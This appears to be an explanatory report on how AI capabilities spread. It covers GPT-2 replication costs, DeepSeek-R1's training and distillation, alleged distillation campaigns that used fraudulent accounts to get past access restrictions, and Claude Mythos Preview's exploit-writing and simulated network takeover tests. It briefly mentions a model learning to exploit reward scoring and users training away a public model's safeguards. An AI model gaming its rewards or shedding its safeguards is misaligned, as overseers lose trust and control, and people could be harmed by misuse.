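Karpathy now runs a project called nanochat, whose contributors try to train a model that beats GPT-2 as quickly as possible on a rented machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target is GPT-2's average score of 0.2565 across 22 benchmarks. When the project began in October 2025, the software developer Simon Willison noted that this took about 12 hours. Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026) describes a three-hour run, and the record table in Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) shows two hours by early March 2026. RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), an automated summary of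 the project, lists a run of 1.65 hours ten days later. The table below shows the cost of all four runs at $24 an hour and the average yearly fall from $43,000.

| Date | Training time | Cost | Average yearly fall since February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 12 hours | $288 | 2.1-fold |
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 | 2.5-fold |
| 4 March 2026 | 2.02 hours | $48 | 2.6-fold |
| 14 March 2026 | 1.65 hours | $40 | 2.7-fold |

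In the last row, the cost falls almost 1,100-fold in 7.1 years, or by a factor of about 2.7 a year (1,100<sup>1/7.1</sup>). At that rate it halves every eight months or so. Even the $40 figure may be out of date, since CLS (2026) announced in June that the company Recursive had set a new nanochat record with an automated research system (*Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system*).

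If hardware accounts for about 1.4-fold a year, as Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume, then better software and data account for about 1.9-fold. That is slower than most estimates for language models in general, which fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that small training runs gain less from new algorithms than large ones do.

But the cost fell less evenly than the average suggests. It fell sevenfold between October and March, when people were working hard on this target. Progress was similarly fast in an older contest to match the smallest GPT-2, where 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes in under two years. So a model can look expensive to copy for years because nobody is trying to do it cheaply, then become cheap to copy within months once people try.

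The $40 figure may be a poor measure of the original danger, because the 22 benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning with short answers, whereas OpenAI was worried about long, believable prose. One of the largest recent savings came from switching to a different training dataset, which cut training time by more than a quarter, but a dataset can suit the benchmarks without improving the prose as much. Still, the margin over GPT-2 is now large. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes an evening project that beat GPT-2's score by half for about a fortieth of the original cost.

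These prices also provide a test of the formula for a follower's lag, ln *R* / ln *G*. With *G* at 2.7, someone with $900 to spend in 2019 would have had to wait almost four years to afford GPT-2. Leahy, who spent about that much, needed four months. The formula failed because Google donated the compute, not because it got the price of training wrong. A donation of that size was plausible only because GPT-2 was cheap by the standards of a large company. Nobody is likely to lend a student the hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute needed for a frontier model today.

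### Was the delay worth it?

Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision from the start, and some called it publicity. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and making it harder for others to reproduce the results. The Brown students wrote to GPT-2's creators several times with questions about the model and its evaluation but got no useful answers. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* reported that the students wanted to show that this kind of work did not require an elite laboratory.

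The complaint about reproducibility seems fair, because other researchers could not check the full model's results without rebuilding it, which took a lot of compute. The claim that secrecy hurt defenders is less convincing. In May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each model, including the full-sized one, under each of two sampling settings, and these were enough to train a detector. But outsiders needed the weights to study what happens when someone adapts the model to a particular kind of propaganda, and only OpenAI's chosen partners had them.

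That choice of partners had a weakness, because a group that depends on the developer for early access might hesitate to publish unflattering results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral board decide who gets access during a staged release.

Defenders of the delay mostly agreed that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous. They argued that a later model might be, and that developers would handle it better if they had already practised holding a model back, sharing it with partners and watching for misuse. Hugging Face, AI21 Labs and Leahy showed restraint, which is some evidence that this practice could spread. Its effect was limited, though, because two students who disagreed were enough to end the period of control.

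Events after the release cannot settle this argument. If GPT-2 was never capable of much harm, the lack of known misuse would have been the same with or without the delay. The delay produced useful knowledge, especially that detection was too unreliable to depend on, but no working defence. People had nothing like a software patch to install before the model came out, a major difference from the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

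A staged release also requires the developer to keep the unreleased model to itself. OpenAI managed this, but Stability AI did not when it tried a similar approach with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the company opened a hosted version, which was far less than the months of study that a staged release is meant to allow.

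Looking back on the February announcement, which he co-wrote, Jack Clark warned against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, because governments rarely give up powers once they have them (quoted in Willison, 2024). He still supported one of the announcement's less noticed recommendations, that governments should systematically monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

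## DeepSeek-R1 and how developers with less compute catch up

GPT-3 took much longer to copy than GPT-2. OpenAI announced it in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and training it took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Connor Leahy, who had copied GPT-2 as an undergraduate, co-founded a research collective called EleutherAI to replicate GPT-3, but by early 2022 its largest model had only 20 billion parameters. Meta came closer in May 2022, almost two years after OpenAI's announcement, when it offered researchers a 175-billion-parameter model, OPT-175B, and described its performance as comparable to GPT-3's. Few people could run a model of that size, because its weights filled about 350 gigabytes of memory and the best AI chip of the time held 80.

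A later advance spread much faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length in writing before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that came close to o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training at about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and o1's at ten times that, though the o1 figure is speculative.

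### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from a base model it already had, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek then trained it, without showing it how to reason, by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a computer can check. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the model's final answer with the correct one. For a programming problem, it ran the model's code against a set of tests.

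For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer *i* earned a reward *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, mostly for being correct. The algorithm then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a base model that already solves hard problems occasionally.

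DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. Over 10,400 rounds of training, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, and its accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it began checking its work and trying alternative approaches.

R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an answer, and was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, in four stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, gives the details:

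1. **Readable examples.** DeepSeek collected thousands of correct solutions from R1-Zero. Human annotators and another DeepSeek model rewrote them in a clearer style, and the base model trained on the results.
2. **Reinforcement learning on checkable questions.** There were about 80,000 of these, in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The model also earned a reward for keeping to one language.
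3. **Training on its own best work.** The model wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. It trained on about 600,000 of these, plus 200,000 examples of other tasks.
4. **Reinforcement learning for general use.** Other models scored the answers for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 rounds, because with more rounds the model could learn to exploit the scoring.

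R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only slightly better than R1-Zero, but its win rate on a test of general chat was 88%, compared with R1-Zero's 25%. So most of the reasoning ability came from practice on checkable problems, and the other stages mainly made the model usable. Guo and colleagues expect the method to work on any task with a reliable automatic check, but not yet on tasks like writing, which lack one. This matters for dangerous capabilities because a computer can check whether a software exploit works much more easily than whether a biological weapon would.

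DeepSeek then used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to train smaller models, including several from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 family. The examples totaled about 4 billion tokens, less than a three-thousandth of the text used to train the base model.

| Model | Total parameters | AIME | PhD-level science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
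| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter model is about a twentieth of R1's size but scored roughly nine-tenths as high on AIME. The smallest models lose much more, and Epoch AI doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities.

### What the reported costs leave out

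DeepSeek published cost estimates of $5.6 million for training V3 and about $294,000 for the additional training that produced R1, both assuming that a chip costs $2 an hour to rent. The $5.6 million is for V3, the model R1 was built on, though people often quote it as the cost of R1.

Neither figure includes salaries, earlier research, failed experiments or the value of any training data that came from other companies' models. US security agencies criticised that last omission in 2026. A competitor starting from nothing would have needed far more than $6 million, but a company that already had a strong base model could add reasoning for about a twentieth of what the base model had cost. Once DeepSeek had published V3's weights, anyone with the skill and a few hundred thousand dollars could do the same.

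### Three ways to make up for a smaller budget

Epoch AI considers whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the developer with less compute more than it helps the leaders.

Inventing better methods is the only way of catching up that could put a follower in front. Having less compute may encourage invention, since a new method that fails costs less on a small training run than on a huge one. DeepSeek developed the group-comparison algorithm behind R1, as well as a design that makes models cheaper to run. But testing ideas takes a lot of compute, and the leaders can also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000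 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI produced the transformer-based language model, the rules for scaling it up and the reasoning model, so there is little reason to expect poorer developers to innovate faster.

Copying is quicker than inventing, even when the leader publishes very little. Suppose a developer has ten plausible ideas, each equally expensive to test, and only one works. Testing them in random order takes 5.5 attempts on average, but a follower who knows which idea worked needs only one. Followers often know less, perhaps only that something worked, but they can still infer that the search is worth funding and roughly what result to aim for. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon matched once someone had shown it was possible.

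For example, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a rival to Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2, within seven months, knowing only the outline of DeepMind's design. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and probably used about half the compute. Reasoning models spread in a similar way after OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

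But knowledge also flows from followers to leaders, especially when followers publish their models. A follower that understands a new method immediately may still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader makes further progress. Epoch AI doubts that copying could offset a tenfold gap in compute.

Training on the leaders' outputs, a form of distillation, probably helps most. The evidence on how much it helps is patchy, because the gain depends on what people measure. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into the Qwen models, the saving in base-training compute was several-fold for PhD-level science questions and more than a hundredfold for a mathematics benchmark. Across a broad range of tasks the gain is smaller. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, though other techniques contributed.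 Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation saves several-fold in compute, but less than tenfold.

If distillation cut the compute a follower needs fivefold, Z.ai's 23-fold compute disadvantage against Anthropic would shrink to under fivefold. The lag formula still gives about 13 months for a gap of that size. Actual lags are shorter, so either distillation helps more than Epoch AI thinks, or copied methods and skilled staff account for much of the difference.

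Followers can end a warning period by catching up with the leading developer, without overtaking it. They can start looking for a technique as soon as they hear that it works, but they can distil a model only once they can use it. A developer that announces a capability but keeps the model private therefore delays distillation without stopping others from looking for the technique.

### The accusations of 2026

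OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, soon after R1 appeared. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs. Lawfare notes that Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models.

Anthropic gave the most detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude models, which Anthropic does not sell in China. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) extended the accusation to six companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale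 Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the allegations against each.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the US agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Used Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok to train V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Used GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Used Claude and Gemini to improve its M2 model |
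| Alibaba | – | Used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models |
| StepFun | – | Used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve Step 4 |
| Z.ai | – | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |

Some cases of distillation are beyond dispute because Chinese researchers published them. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an article carried by The Straits Times. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from o1 to train a Qwen model. In another from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages. These projects were far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic alleges.

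Anthropic's accusations are credible, but outsiders cannot verify them because the underlying records are unpublished. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and the data attached to requests, and that some accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The case against MiniMax looks strongest, because Anthropic observed the campaign while it was still running and the timing fitted MiniMax's product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, as a competitor and as a supporter of limits on chip exports to China.

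The alleged campaigns differ greatly in scale. Epoch AI uses a rough figure of about 10,000 tokens per exchange, taken from the researcher Nathan Lambert. At that rate, MiniMax could have collected some 130 billion tokens, many times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only about 1.5 billion. But a small number of exchanges can still be valuable. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and write out the reasoning behind finished responses.

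The public evidence that R1 itself was trained on the outputs of US models is weak. The US agencies list the models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train V3 and R1, but most of them, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out after R1 and could have contributed only to later versions. DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not deliberately add such text in the final phase of base training. R1 may therefore have learned something from OpenAI's models, but nobody has publicly shown how much. The reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero needed only problems and correct answers, not a stronger model to imitate.

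The evidence the agencies published does not fully support their broadest claim, that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, or their statement that the Chinese government probably knew. SecureWorld describes the statement about the government as an inference. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too.

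China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry also accused American companies of distilling Chinese models. In at least one reported case, the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data, a finding by the *South China Morning Post* that Tom's Hardware mentions in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation is legal and widespread, and the dispute is mainly about fake accounts, broken terms of service and whether collection on this scale amounts to theft.

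### Attempts to stop distillation

Anthropic now screens its traffic for signs of distillation, shares technical evidence with other companies and checks more carefully who opens certain kinds of account. The US agencies recommend going further and secretly giving suspected distillers less detailed answers or a weaker model. Secrecy makes it harder for a distiller to notice and switch accounts, but an honest customer who uses the model heavily could also get worse answers without knowing why.

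The White House promised in April 2026 to share information with AI companies about such campaigns and help them coordinate. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and US officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The regulators said they were open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments.

None of this is likely to stop distillation completely. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, in which case the model's owner sees only ordinary use. After its February report, Anthropic found and disrupted further campaigns by seven China-based laboratories, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Better detection could still make copying slower and more expensive. Michael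 Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that better detection would also leave companies that depend on distillation with less reliable foundations, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Slowing the distillation of dangerous capabilities also matters because a distilled model may not refuse to misuse them. Anthropic expects that it will probably lack the original's safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests. If the developer who distilled the model then publishes its weights, nobody can add reliable safeguards afterwards. Guo and colleagues warn that users of a public model like R1 can train away its protections.

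### What still holds followers back

Chips remain the biggest obstacle. American export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy, and the US government announced further restrictions in November 2026. Companies can partly get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and China may eventually make enough of its own. But Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and Tang Jie of Z.ai has suggested it may be widening.

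Followers also need compute to run their models during training, as well as to serve customers, because in reinforcement learning the model has to produce millions of long answers to learn from. Checking those answers can also be slow. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long, and R1 was not much better at it than V3. A distilled model can imitate a stronger model's solutions, but Epoch AI expects that followers will still need to build their own practice tasks and do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to match the leaders across many kinds of work.

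Leaders can keep those practice tasks private, along with their training data and unpublished methods. They can also reserve their strongest models for selected customers or their own research, so followers can't distil them.

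## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer finds a dangerous capability and gives defenders a head start

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not put on general sale. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and it could often turn a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could fix important software before anyone hostile had a similar model. Defenders could use this time to repair programs, whereas OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 had given them little to do except study the problem. Anthropic and others published counts of the repairs.

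### Who knew before 7 April

The model existed for at least a month before the public heard of it, and at least 42 days before Anthropic announced it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, staff began using an early version on 24 February. Results during training had already suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so Anthropic, for the first time, spent 24 hours checking whether a model might damage its internal systems before letting staff use it widely.

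Anthropic gives no date for the first test that revealed the hacking ability. Its security researchers wrote on 7 April about what they had found "over the past month", so they probably knew by early March.

Some outsiders also knew early. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme for defenders, mentions continuing talks with US officials and says that many partner companies had already used the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave pre-release versions to outside testers, including government organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes its first tests as "pre-deployment". The public first learned of the model on 26 March, 12 days before the official announcement. *Fortune* reported that an accidental data leak had revealed Claude Mythos and a draft post warning of its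 cybersecurity risks, and Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model.

### What the tests found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple search method. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model to find a security flaw, and left it to read the code and run experiments. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and another copy weeded out trivial reports at the end. The researchers looked for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's developers did not know about, so the model could not have memorised them from its training data.

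Mythos Preview found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

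The model's ability to write exploits was the bigger surprise. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser, which Mozilla then fixed. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit the unpatched version, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a benchmark of 250 attempts. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out the sandbox that normally isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Across this test and a version without those two flaws, Mythos Preview used four different flaws and Opus 4.6 used only one.

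Another test used about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 gained full control of none. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Every frontier developer is pursuing those improvements, so others were likely to reach the same ability without aiming for it. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, also for release to a limited group.

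Anthropic chose to limit access because of the cyber results, though its own safety policy did not require it to. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the most worrying part was the model's ability to combine several steps into a complete attack. Anthropic also lacked safeguards good enough for a general release. It monitored the partners' use for signs of misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because the partners' work required finding flaws and testing exploits.

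### A simulated attack on a company

AISI published its first results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The hardest test the model passed was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level tasks that no model could do before April 2025.

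AISI later tested a newer version, which finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second simulation, involving industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the first version had failed. Ten attempts is a small sample, and if the two versions were equally good at the corporate attack, the newer one would still do this much better by chance nearly one time in five.

These networks were easier targets than most real ones. AISI gave the model network access at the start, nobody was defending the networks, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself once it had access to their networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

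### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its programme for defenders Project Glasswing. The 11 outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. It also promised a public report within 90 days.

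This arrangement favoured organisations whose software many others depend on, since one fix to Microsoft's software or Linux can protect millions of people. But hospitals and small software companies could not use the model on their own systems and had to wait for their suppliers to release fixes.

Anthropic widened access in stages. At the end of April the White House urged it not to, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 2 June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was giving access to about 150 more organisations. In August it announced access to the model's successor through security products, along with a $35 million fund for open-source security, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more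 defenders* (2026). In October it moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme that had three levels of access and was open to applications from any qualified security team.

Anthropic also searched open-source software for flaws itself. A person normally checks each flaw before Anthropic reports it to the maintainers, who then have 90 days to fix it before the details become public. Anthropic may withhold the details for up to 45 more days to give users time to install the fix. In the meantime, it publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which doesn't reveal the flaw but lets anyone confirm later that Anthropic knew about it on that date.

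The deadlines will be much shorter for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, maintainers will have 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. A short deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the same flaw soon, but it helps only if the maintainers can meet it.

### What the head start bought

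Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

The total of 10,000 may be too high. Independent firms and Anthropic checked flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical, and found that 91% were real but only 62% deserved that rating. If the partners' count relies on the model's ratings, the same error rate would reduce it to about 6,000. The update also doesn't give the number of flaws that the partners had fixed.

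Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. That is about as many as it fixed in all of 2025 plus February and March 2026. It fixed 20 to 30 a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March, for a total of 360 to 500.

Mythos Preview found roughly three-quarters of the bugs Mozilla fixed in April. Mozilla fixed 271 of these in Firefox 150 and around 37 in other releases. Outsiders reported another 41 bugs, and Mozilla found the rest with other AI models or older techniques. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. One such bug is usually not enough to break into a user's computer, since Firefox has several layers of defence. Mozilla saw the model repeatedly fail to get through one of those layers because of a design change the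 company had made earlier.

Mozilla's preparation mattered as much as its access to Mythos Preview. It had begun in February with flaws that Anthropic sent it, then built a system around Opus 4.6 that searched the code, removed duplicates and tracked every bug until the fix shipped. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla only had to swap it in. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and few open-source projects have nearly that many contributors.

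Other organisations' records show a similar jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted publicly registered flaws from 21 organisations and found that the number rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more to look for flaws, partly with Anthropic's $100 million, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

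### Where the repairs stalled

Open-source software has fared less well. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dashboard that tracks each flaw from discovery to repair, and a mailing-list post at Openwall (2026) preserves some of its May figures.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
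| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

By November, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws they knew about. Between the two dates, they received about 3,500 new reports and produced 532 patches. At that rate, fixing the remaining 4,458 flaws would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported no more.

The comparison is rough because the November figures include flaws found by all Claude models. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that Anthropic had just removed many duplicates from its count of reports. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably misses some patches. Correcting for these problems would probably not raise the share from one in eight to more than half.

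Work piled up first at the checking stage. Six outside security firms reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates, about one in six, and confirmed 94% of those as real. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws had reached a maintainer by this route. Some of the others were already known, but Anthropic says many were waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them. It sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them.

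Companies that used the models also needed experts. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security vendors got the best results when experienced researchers guided the work and separated exploitable flaws from noise. The security company XBOW found Mythos Preview extremely good at auditing source code but less good at confirming that an exploit worked.

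Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to write the fix. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By November they had responded to 71% of its reports. The longest deadline, 135 days, had by then expired for the 1,596 reports made before 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, nearly 1,000 of them had passed the deadline with no known fix, though the number would be lower if many were duplicates.

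Companies can patch their own code faster because they don't have to convince an outside maintainer that a bug is real or wait for that person to find time to fix it. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used the ordinary model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November.

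The last delay is the time users take to install a fix. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. Attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then exploit it on machines that haven't been updated. In an Anthropic test on 18 recent Firefox patches, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of them by itself. In 2020, by contrast, the security company Mandiant studied 25 flaws that attackers had exploited after a fix existed, and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit. Finding and fixing flaws faster can therefore leave users who are slow to update worse off for a while.

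### Was the lead as large as Anthropic implied?

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Critics soon argued that much cheaper models could already find them. The best-known challenge came from AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, gave a range of other models the vulnerable code behind two of Anthropic's showcase findings.

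All eight models he tried recognised a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder to identify. One small open-weight model explained it fully and another came close, but a third, which had done well on FreeBSD, labelled the code secure.

Another security company, Vidoc Security, used larger public models. *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes how the company gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 the code in sections and reproduced the flaws in FreeBSD, OpenBSD and the cryptography library Botan. Vidoc called the overall results mixed.

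But Fort had told his models where to look. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Fort's models received the relevant code and helpful context. Mythos Preview had started with a whole project, and a large project can contain hundreds of thousands of files.

Some models also reported flaws in safe code. At a reader's suggestion, Fort gave six of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one correctly called it safe every time, and three wrongly reported a flaw every time. A reviewer learns nothing from a model that reports a flaw in both the broken and the repaired code.

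AISLE answered the first criticism by releasing a tool that searches an entire codebase. According to AISLE's *System Over Model*, the tool repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw with models as small as the 3.6-billion-parameter one. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar then ran the tool on about 50 files with two open-weight models. The models seemed to miss the flaw at first, and a second run found it, but buried among false alarms. AISLE also reports that it found as many FreeBSD flaws in April as Mythos Preview did, while using cheaper models.

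So the critics have a good case on finding flaws, because both defenders and attackers could have found many of these bugs before April with models already on sale. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage may lie mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter. That would help defenders a lot, because the time spent checking reported flaws was one of the things holding them back.

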